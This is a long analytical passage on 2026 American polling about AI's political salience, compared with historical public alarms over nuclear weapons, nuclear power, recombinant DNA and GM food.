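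The September answers also don't suggest that most people had adopted Coxon's view of the danger. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The larger group's view is closer to Dario Amodei's proposal for pacing than to the ban Coxon had suggested.

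### How the question and the sample change the figures

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. The size of the gap varied widely, and much of that variation seems to come from the answer options the surveys offered.

In Pew's June poll, 37 per cent of people said they were equally concerned and excited. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and more than five times as many were more concerned than excited. Quinnipiac's March question about harm and good had no middle answer, and worried people outnumbered hopeful ones by only about eight to five.

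The negative shares in the two polls are nearly the same (52 and 55 per cent), but the positive shares are 25 points apart. Many people who take the middle answer would apparently lean towards optimism if they had to choose. The comparison isn't exact, because a person can expect a technology to do more good than harm without being excited about it. Still, quoting only Pew would make the public sound more hostile than it is, while quoting Quinnipiac alone would exaggerate its enthusiasm.

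Roser left out polls from opt-in panels, where people who click through a survey carelessly, or for a small payment, can make a rare belief look common. As an extreme example, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed.

This problem is worst for rare answers. If 3 per cent of a sample answer at random, they will barely affect a finding that half the country is worried about AI, but they could easily double the share who call it the most important issue. YouGov's figures for the parties are less vulnerable because the percentages are large. AP-NORC, which recruits its panel at random, also found a similar difference between Democrats and Republicans.

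### AI's rank among voters' priorities

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports monthly answers to an open-ended question that has long been the standard measure of how important the public considers an issue. Its nearest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In July, fewer than one in 200 of the 1,200 adults Gallup (2026) interviewed by telephone gave an answer in that category.

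In the same month, Pew Research Center asked about half of the respondents to its *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) to name the one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates discuss. Two per cent named technology or AI. Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts to choose the top priority for Congress from a list that included AI (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026).

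The table shows these answers next to those about war and foreign policy because the United States had been fighting Iran since early in the year.

| Question | When | AI or technology | War or foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research: top priority for Congress, from a list | May 2026 | 1% | 2% (conflict with Iran) |
| Pew Research Center: one issue for candidates to discuss, open | July 2026 | 2% | 4% (foreign policy) |
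| Gallup: most important problem, open | July 2026 | under 0.5% | 3% (war in the Middle East) |
| Gallup: most important problem, open | September 2026 | 1% | 7% (war in the Middle East) |

AI's share is tiny, but so is the war's in the first three rows. Questions that allow only one answer, or ask what comes to mind first, pick up little besides the biggest worries. Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that in October about seven in ten registered voters wanted ending the war to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, but few of them would have named it first. So the one or two per cent for AI doesn't mean that everyone else thought it unimportant.

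The war is also an example of an event that did change the public's priorities. The share of Gallup's respondents who named war in the Middle East rose from less than half a per cent in February to 5 per cent in March and 8 per cent in April. After the AI break-ins became public in July, the technology category went from less than half a per cent to 1 per cent in August and September. It had also been at 1 per cent in April, and given rounding and the sample size, the rise might not reflect any real change. Gallup began its September interviews a week before Coxon resigned, so that poll could have caught only part of the reaction to him.

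Counting answers about jobs as concern about AI would add little. Only 1 per cent of respondents named unemployment or jobs in September, so even if all of them had been thinking of AI, the total for AI would have been about 2 per cent.

Pew's July survey shows how much offering a list of issues changes people's answers. Pew gave the other half of its respondents a choice of the economy, immigration, foreign policy, healthcare, education or "other". Healthcare rose from 4 per cent on the open question to 19 per cent on the list, and the economy from 27 to 47 per cent. On the open question, 27 per cent had given no answer, and the list gave people like them something to choose. AI wasn't on Pew's list and might have gained too if it had been, but Navigator did list AI and only 1 per cent chose it.

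Polls from October, a month after the alarm, give a similar picture. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 28 September to 4 October that included 3,917 registered voters. Voters could call as many issues as they liked "very important" to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Is Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy came first at 84 per cent, followed by the future of democracy at 73 and healthcare at 68. Majorities also called education, immigration and foreign policy very important. The summary doesn't list AI among the issues with a majority.

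Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped Gallup's list at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) covers a poll from 2–5 October, less than four weeks after the resignation.

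This fits poorly with agenda-setting theory, because coverage of AI had been far above its 2022 level for more than three years, yet the most direct measure of salience was still at or below 1 per cent. A defender of the theory could reply that AI remained a small share of all news, or that the theory should be tested by comparing AI with other subjects. Prices and the war were also in the news all year, and people could see petrol prices for themselves.

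### Why worried voters didn't make AI a priority

The simplest explanation is that other problems, such as being unable to afford groceries, give people a more urgent reason to vote than fear of what an AI system might do in 2030. Polls about nuclear war have shown the same gap between fear and priority.

Voters also had little reason to think that either party would handle AI better, so even those who cared most about AI would have struggled to choose a candidate on that basis. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports which party Americans agreed with on twelve areas of policy. On AI, 22 per cent agreed with the Democrats, 23 per cent with the Republicans and 51 per cent with neither. The next highest share agreeing with neither party was 33 per cent, on the budget deficit.

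Politicians may also be vague about AI because voters don't seem to care about it. Parties work out clear positions on subjects that they expect to win votes. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), conducted in the spring, only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff put AI or data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, against 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. If politicians' vagueness in turn keeps voters from basing their choice on AI, a common worry can remain politically weak for a long time.

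Some people also feel that they can't do anything about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His remark is only one example, but it resembles what Trippenbach and colleagues heard in their focus groups, where people rarely saw even job losses as a reason for political action.

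### A new gap between the parties

In Pew's first survey, in 2021, 31 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were level at about 50 per cent. In June 2026 the figure was 56 per cent for Democrats and 49 per cent for Republicans.

The gap between the parties was larger on some of the autumn questions. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. YouGov found a 24-point difference on its question about "very serious" risks. The parties may have moved further apart after June, but the questions are too different to be sure.

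Donald Trump is one possible cause of the gap between the parties. He opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, and people who trust him may have adopted his view. Democrats may have reacted against it, and 67 per cent of all adults disapproved of his handling of AI. But the party out of power also tends to be more pessimistic about nearly everything. Saad found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues in 2026, and Republicans had been the more worried party about AI when Joe Biden was president. Some of the gap may therefore have little to do with AI.

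Despite this gap, AI divided the parties less than many other subjects did. Majorities of both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. They differed more on other priorities, with Republicans putting more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. A politician who proposed safety rules could find support in both parties, but would lose some Republicans if the rules seemed likely to help China.

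In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. This distrust makes it less clear that executives' warnings persuade the public. People might discount a warning from someone they don't trust, or they might be more alarmed that such a person is in charge of a dangerous technology. The poll can't separate these reactions. It also found that 86 per cent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but the requirement was easy to support because the poll mentioned no drawback except delay.

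### What the campaign and the vote showed

The AI industry treated the elections as important even though few voters based their choice on AI. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action.

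This spending shows how much the donors thought was at stake, but not what voters cared about. An early target of the fund was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. An advertisement against him attacked his former work at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration agency ICE. Its makers evidently thought that immigration would hurt him more than his views on AI would. They may have thought AI too minor an issue to change votes, or known that most voters would agree with him about it. In either case, low salience can help a well-funded minority, who can campaign on other issues to defeat candidates whose AI policies they oppose.

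The results for Congress can't show how much AI mattered, because a vote for a candidate can reflect a voter's views on any subject. In Kiley and colleagues' survey, for example, 63 per cent of voters considered Trump a factor in their choice.

The local votes on data centres are more informative, because people voted on a single question. Opponents won 40 of the 41. Voters didn't have to weigh data centres against inflation, so the issue could decide the outcome even if it ranked low nationally. It could also affect candidates. Kiley and colleagues found that 61 per cent of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, and 8 per cent liked them. Among Republican voters, 44 per cent disliked such officials and 14 per cent liked them.

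These votes show that an AI-related worry can sway voters when it is local and appears on the ballot as a separate issue. They aren't evidence that voters wanted action on catastrophic risk, which wasn't on any comparable ballot.

### Americans compared with other countries

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in most of the other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. The United States and Italy had the highest share of people who were more concerned, at 50 per cent. In South Korea, which has a large technology industry and uses AI heavily, the share was 16 per cent.

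A 2024 Ipsos survey found an even larger gap, with 83 per cent of respondents in China saying that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and in countries such as China its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population, so the true gap is probably smaller, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain it. Neither survey asked about extinction, and both came before the alarm of 2026, so they can't show whether the fear that spread in the United States that September also spread elsewhere.

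Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. Economic problems came first worldwide, but Americans most often named politics, as people did in only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). AI therefore competed with different issues for public attention in different countries, and it might get more attention where politics is calmer or prices are steadier.

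## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The 2023 extinction statement compared the risk from AI with that of nuclear war. Pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear weapons since 1945, and their polls are a long record of how the public treats a catastrophe many people fear but that hasn't happened. Nuclear power has a different history. The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant probably killed nobody, yet American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years afterward.

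### The freeze movement

Public interest in nuclear weapons had already collapsed once before the 1980s. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* covers the decline of protest between 1963 and 1980. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The superpowers kept building more weapons, but mushroom clouds and fallout largely disappeared from the news, and the Vietnam War gave activists something more urgent to oppose. Downs's cycle describes this period well, because attention fell while the problem grew.

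Relations between the superpowers worsened around 1980. President Ronald Reagan increased military spending, and one of his defence officials said that people could survive a nuclear war in covered ditches if there were "enough shovels to go around". Campaigners proposed a freeze, in which both sides would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how Catholic bishops, Presbyterians, Baptists and film stars took up the idea. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York. That November, voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot.

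In polls, up to eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and reported 77 per cent support for a mutual freeze, with little difference by sex, age, income or education. But most people didn't write to their representatives, join a group, give money or sign a petition. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who backed the freeze, lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan. The economy was growing, so his loss doesn't mean that voters opposed the freeze, but few can have based their vote on it.

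### What studies of "The Day After" found

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City and leaves people in the surrounding towns dying of radiation sickness. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million. Nuclear freeze groups obtained copies beforehand and organised viewing parties, while conservatives warned of mass hysteria. Some doctors in the movement kept the next day free to help distressed viewers, but the hotlines received few calls.

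Researchers knew the broadcast date of *The Day After* in advance, so they could interview people before the film as well as after it, which is rarely possible with a real disaster. Adams et al. (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, telephoned people across the country on the evening of the broadcast. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, used the film to test agenda-setting in one city. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same households two weeks before the film and again afterwards.

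| Study | People interviewed | What changed | What didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams et al. | 510 before and 418 after, nationwide | 58% declined to say whether Reagan or Mondale was likelier to preside over a nuclear war, up from 47% | Views on a freeze, on disarmament, and on how likely or severe a war would be |
| Miller and Quarles | 92 before and 232 after, in Knoxville, Tennessee | Viewers became more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern | The importance of nuclear war compared with inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad |
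| Schofield and Pavelchak | The same households before and after | People thought more about nuclear war and felt less able to prevent it, but more of them intended to act | Views on nuclear policy, according to Fiske's review |

Adams and his team measured only the first reaction, before people had time to discuss the film. But Fiske found the same lack of effect on policy preferences in more than a dozen studies, some of them conducted months later. One reason is that a large majority already supported a freeze, so support had little room to grow. The film also showed what a nuclear war would be like but not how to prevent one.

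The only political change favoured Reagan, the opposite of what both sides had expected. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the Adams study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak recorded also occurred in people who hadn't watched the film. They attribute this partly to the publicity around it, and Fiske agrees. Real events are another possible cause, since Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast. Findings also differ on whether the film made people feel more helpless. Fiske's review reports no effect on their sense of political influence.

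The extra thinking about nuclear war faded after several weeks. Psychologists also use the word "salience", but for how often a subject comes to mind rather than how it ranks against others. The Knoxville results suggest that a film can affect one without the other, though the sample was small.

Fiske argues that thinking more about a subject usually strengthens people's existing views instead of changing them. Overpeck gives the example of two families whom a television news programme followed as they watched the film. The Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, called it propaganda, while the Bartons, who supported the freeze, hoped it would shake people out of their complacency. Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, and neither changed its opinion that evening.

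Reagan may have been an exception. He saw the film about a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Overpeck sees no immediate effect on policy, since Reagan still sent new missiles to Europe. The film may have had a slower effect, but nobody can isolate its influence, because the Soviet Union had also shot down a Korean airliner that September and nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for an attack in November. Any effect on policy probably came through Reagan himself, because public opinion on policy had hardly moved.

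### Why people seldom named the war they feared

In surveys Fiske reviewed, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. Fiske concluded that people in effect gave themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet most seldom worried about it. Rendall (2022) notes in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that few Americans in the 1980s considered nuclear war one of the country's most important problems, except for a few years mid-decade.

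In 1986, Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick asked people why they had not chosen the threat of nuclear war as the most important problem. According to Rendall, the most common answer was that nuclear war was "something to worry about for the distant future", while unemployment, inflation or budget cuts were a problem "here and now". These people had taken the question to be about the present, so their answer was sensible and did not mean they had forgotten or dismissed the danger. The standard open question can therefore miss fears about the future.

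People's explanations of their own answers aren't always reliable, however, so an experiment with different wordings is a better test. Krosnick later helped run one, which randomly gave 906 adults one of four open questions in September 2009 (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011).

| Question | Economy or unemployment | Terrorism | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
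| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 6% | 3% |
| Most serious future problem for the world, if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 10% | 2% |

The wording greatly changed the share of people naming the economy, and the share naming global warming or the environment rose from 1 to 25 per cent. This supports the idea that the standard question misses worries about the future. But nuclear weapons stayed near the bottom, and the 3 per cent who named them in one group were only about six people. This suggests that distance in time isn't the only reason people leave nuclear war out, though it doesn't show that Schuman and his colleagues were wrong about the 1980s, because the Cold War had been over for almost two decades by 2009.

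Rendall offers other reasons. Many people may find a nuclear war hard to picture because they are too young to remember Hiroshima. They may also have a "finite pool of worry", so a new problem pushes out an old one. And the threat of nuclear war has no easy solution, which makes it tempting to put off dealing with it.

Americans have continued to fear nuclear war without making it a high priority. In 2018, survey respondents put their lifetime chance of being affected by a nuclear attack at close to 50 per cent, but in 2022, months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem. YouGov's *Most Democrats and one-third of Republicans think it's likely the U.S. will* (2025), based on an opt-in panel, found that 46 per cent thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan,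 2025) still describes the issue as having low salience for the public, who know little about it.

### American opinion after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident closely fits the definition of a focusing event. It received unusual publicity because *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas less than two weeks earlier.

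Public opinion on nuclear power shifted less after Three Mile Island than the coverage might suggest. In a 1976 Cambridge Reports poll, 48 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 31 per cent opposed it, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. After the accident, 42 per cent told the same firm that it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, but another 42 per cent said it hadn't affected their opinion. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* describes "moderate gains in opposition" in the two main poll series of the time.

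The larger change in public opinion took years. In a 1994 review of three decades of polls, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap found that opponents of new plants came to outnumber supporters in the early 1980s. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, in which a Soviet reactor exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe, strengthened the opposition. Most Americans who changed sides had probably done so by then, which would explain why a much worse accident didn't transform opinion again.

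Public support later recovered, though not steadily. In 2015 Gallup found 51 per cent in favour of nuclear energy and 43 per cent against. A year later 54 per cent were against, the first majority opposed since Gallup began asking in 1994 (Common Dreams, 2016). No accident had happened in between, and support had fallen most among Republicans. *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy* (Bisconti, 2022) reported the highest support in a survey series that began in 1983. Fear of nuclear power can therefore fade, and accidents are not the only thing that affects it.

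### Frames, quantity of coverage, and dread

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani attributed the turn against nuclear power to how the media described it. In a 1989 study of television news, magazines, cartoons and opinion columns since 1945, they found that the framing of nuclear power as progress had gone almost unchallenged for a quarter of a century. Journalists accepted that the bomb was terrible, but treated nuclear power as its opposite. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, the national press hardly noticed, because reporters had no ready way of seeing the accident as part of a larger problem.

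Rival ways of framing nuclear power developed in the 1970s. In one, it was a runaway technology that its makers could no longer control. In another, the main issue was public accountability, because companies and regulators were hiding the risks. Others held that nuclear power cost too much or that solar power and conservation were better. After the 1973 oil embargo, supporters gained a new argument, that nuclear power offered energy independence. By 1979, journalists had several ways to interpret an accident. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how the runaway technology and public accountability frames became the main ones after Three Mile Island, when *Time* put the reactor on its cover under the words "Nuclear Nightmare".

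The comparison with 1966 is persuasive, since both accidents involved a partial meltdown and only the later one became a national crisis. But the accidents also differed, because the emergency in Pennsylvania lasted for days and the governor advised pregnant women and young children living near the plant to leave. Gamson and Modigliani thought people combined news reports with their own experience and conversations, and didn't claim that the media simply caused the change in opinion. Campaigners also supplied some of the ideas. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that borrows Gamson and Modigliani's method, finds that opponents used themes such as "Pandora's Box" and "Devil's Bargain" during the three decades before the accident.

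Allan Mazur, another sociologist, made the simpler claim that heavy coverage of a disputed technology raises opposition even when the articles are balanced, and that opposition falls again when reporters move on. On his account, most readers notice that a technology keeps appearing alongside talk of danger and decide that it's better to be safe, without weighing the arguments. In a poll taken a week after the Three Mile Island accident, only 23 per cent of people in the Rocky Mountain states considered themselves well informed about it despite the enormous coverage, which is consistent with such casual reading.

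Mazur's claim explains jumps in opposition just after an accident better than it explains the long trend. Opponents of nuclear power overtook supporters in the early 1980s, when Three Mile Island was no longer front-page news. *The Day After* also fits the claim poorly, because weeks of publicity did not change opinion on nuclear policy. Mazur could reply that the film was about weapons, which nearly everyone already regarded as dangerous, so hearing about the danger again had little effect. If so, the quantity of coverage matters mainly while many people are still undecided.

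The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, and found that these qualities fell into two main groups. One, dread, combines a lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other, unfamiliarity, describes hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements followed expected deaths much more closely, which helps explain why experts and the public could argue about safety without convincing each other.

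People also wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded most. Slovic's account explains why an accident with few or no deaths could have such large consequences, because people who think experts don't fully understand a technology see a small accident as a sign of worse to come. But dread and unfamiliarity don't explain the timing. Radiation was just as invisible in 1965, and reactors were even newer, yet most Americans supported them. Dread doesn't guarantee salience either, since people dreaded nuclear war more than almost anything and still put inflation first. Most plausibly, these qualities made nuclear power easy to fear, and new ways of framing it, along with accidents, gave people reasons to act on that fear.

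### Did one accident end American reactor building?

The American nuclear industry was already in trouble before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for its decline. They think the accident frightened the public and regulators then added expensive rules, so reactors could no longer compete. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculate that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 happened before the accident. The last order had come in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

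*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Hultman, attributes nuclear power's problems mainly to economic conditions. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. After the oil shocks, it slowed to about 3 per cent. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. Interest rates then reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that had to borrow for years before selling any power. Some companies had also started building with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

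These figures show that the decline began before the accident. The accident may still have contributed, because 60 per cent of the cancellations came after it. The fate of the reactors ordered after 1973 is weaker evidence than it looks, since utilities cancelled some of them only after the accident and might otherwise have finished them. Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules raised costs and delayed some plants, and that the accident damaged the industry's credibility.

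Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet and held back innovation in nuclear physics. The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the accident. Orders might have revived when interest rates fell later in the 1980s. But utilities still had too much capacity, and a 1978 law had opened the market to independent producers, who built smaller and cheaper plants. A quick revival therefore seems unlikely, though a later one is harder to rule out.

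### Why France kept building

France drew the opposite conclusion from the same oil shock. It produced almost no oil of its own, and in 1974 Pierre Messmer's government announced a huge reactor programme to replace imports. By 1990 nuclear plants supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

Slovic and his colleagues later surveyed people in France and the United States and found that the French thought nuclear power about as risky as Americans did, but had more trust in the experts and officials who ran it and saw a greater need for it. France also had serious protests. In 1977 a demonstrator died during a march against a reactor at Creys-Malville, and in 1981 President François Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, after years of local resistance.

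The bigger difference was who made the decisions. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered series of similar reactors from one main supplier, and the government backed its borrowing. American reactors belonged to dozens of separate utilities, which used many different designs and had to satisfy state regulators, courts and often private lenders. Opponents had many places to intervene in the United States but few in France. Costs rose in France too, according to Koomey, but the government could carry on regardless. We can't say how much of the outcome was due to politics and how much to France's lack of domestic fuel, because we can't observe France with American institutions.

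### When worry changes policy

Fiske found that antinuclear activists held much the same opinions about nuclear war as everyone else, only somewhat more strongly. They differed mainly in thinking about it every day and believing they could help prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought a war fairly likely. They believed that people could survive it but didn't believe they could prevent it. So what people do depends largely on what they think will work, and isn't determined by how afraid they are or how much they think about the threat.

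Fear and brief attention affected nuclear weapons and nuclear power differently, partly because reactors were easier to obstruct locally. Supporters of a nuclear weapons freeze could vote for it in a state referendum, but no state controlled the missiles, and an agreement needed both superpowers. Opponents of a reactor could attend a hearing, go to court or put pressure on county officials. Even a delay helped them, because the utility had to keep paying interest on a plant that earned nothing.

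The Three Mile Island accident gave opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island a rule they could use long after reporters had left Pennsylvania. After the accident, federal regulators began to require evacuation plans for the area around each nuclear plant. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could get people off Long Island safely and refused to take part in one. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* describes Shoreham as recently completed, after 12 years and at a cost of $4.2 billion. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the plant, which had never sold any electricity.

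## Recombinant DNA and genetically modified food

Genetic engineering caused two public alarms. The scientists who invented it raised the first in the 1970s, and that alarm faded within a few years. The second began in the late 1990s, when campaigners, shoppers and newspapers turned against genetically modified (GM) food while many scientists tried to reassure them. Europeans were still wary of GM food two decades later.

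### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could put it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) warned that new genes might therefore spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

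The signatories asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the postponement might prevent some worthwhile research.

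Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium was easier to accept than the AI pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, because it covered only a few kinds of experiment, the leaders of the field had asked for it, and few companies had money at stake yet.

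In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to let most of the research resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the researchers it funded and published them on 23 June 1976.

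### The Cambridge hearings

On the same day, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, questioned Harvard scientists at a crowded public hearing. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments, and some of its biologists objected. In a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

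After a second hearing in July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked for a review board to study the question. The city manager thought a board of supporters and opponents would create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976), so he appointed a panel of citizens instead.

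The panel recommended allowing the research under rules stricter than the federal ones. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and unanimously adopted the panel's rules. Even Vellucci voted for them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. So people who weren't scientists accepted the risk after studying it, even though they had the power to refuse. But Cambridge was unusual, since Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were among its largest employers.

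### Why the first alarm faded

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories, including those of private companies, which the NIH guidelines didn't bind. Biologists lobbied hard against such laws. Kennedy withdrew support for his bill that September, and none of the bills became law.

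By then many biologists had changed their minds about the danger. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes researchers gave it. Cohen reported experiments suggesting that bacteria could combine foreign DNA in nature, though critics replied that he had shown only that this could happen under favourable laboratory conditions. Watson said publicly that he regretted the moratorium.

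Biologists had an interest in reaching this conclusion, since they wanted to get on with their work. But several of them had been willing to delay that work in 1974, when they thought the danger might be serious. The specialists at Falmouth also knew much more about epidemics than the molecular biologists who wrote the original letter.

This reassessment fits the timing better than the other likely causes. The NIH guidelines can't have ended the alarm alone, because most of the Cambridge dispute and all the bills of 1977 came after them, but they did let Congress leave the matter to an existing agency. Useful products came too late, since researchers first made human insulin in bacteria in 1978 and US regulators approved it for patients in 1982. Insulin and the absence of any known outbreak from a laboratory probably helped keep the alarm from returning. An outbreak would almost certainly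 have revived the bills, although a few years without an accident is weak evidence about rare disasters.

Downs's cycle, in which interest fades while the problem remains, fits this case badly because most experts had concluded that the problem was much smaller than they had feared.

In Cambridge, the review board did nothing after 1977 until the council revived it in 1980 to consider commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The city later became a world centre of biotechnology. Clear rules may have helped, but companies wanted to be near the two universities anyway, so Cambridge Day probably gives the city's ordinance too much credit when it says the ordinance led to the boom. In June 2026, actors restaged the first hearing in the same room, according to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*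 (2026).

### From soya shipments to "Frankenfoods"

British shoppers at first accepted food made with genetic engineering. In *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for the British Parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) note that vegetarian cheese made using modified yeast went on sale in the early 1990s. Two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995–96. Neither product drew much lasting criticism in the press.

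Two events in 1996 changed the situation. In March the health minister told Parliament that people had probably caught a new form of a fatal brain disease from eating beef infected with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe. That autumn, ships began bringing in American soya that mixed GM and ordinary beans. Manufacturers used soya in many processed foods, so shoppers who had been able to choose whether to buy GM tomato paste, which was labelled, would now eat GM ingredients without knowing it.

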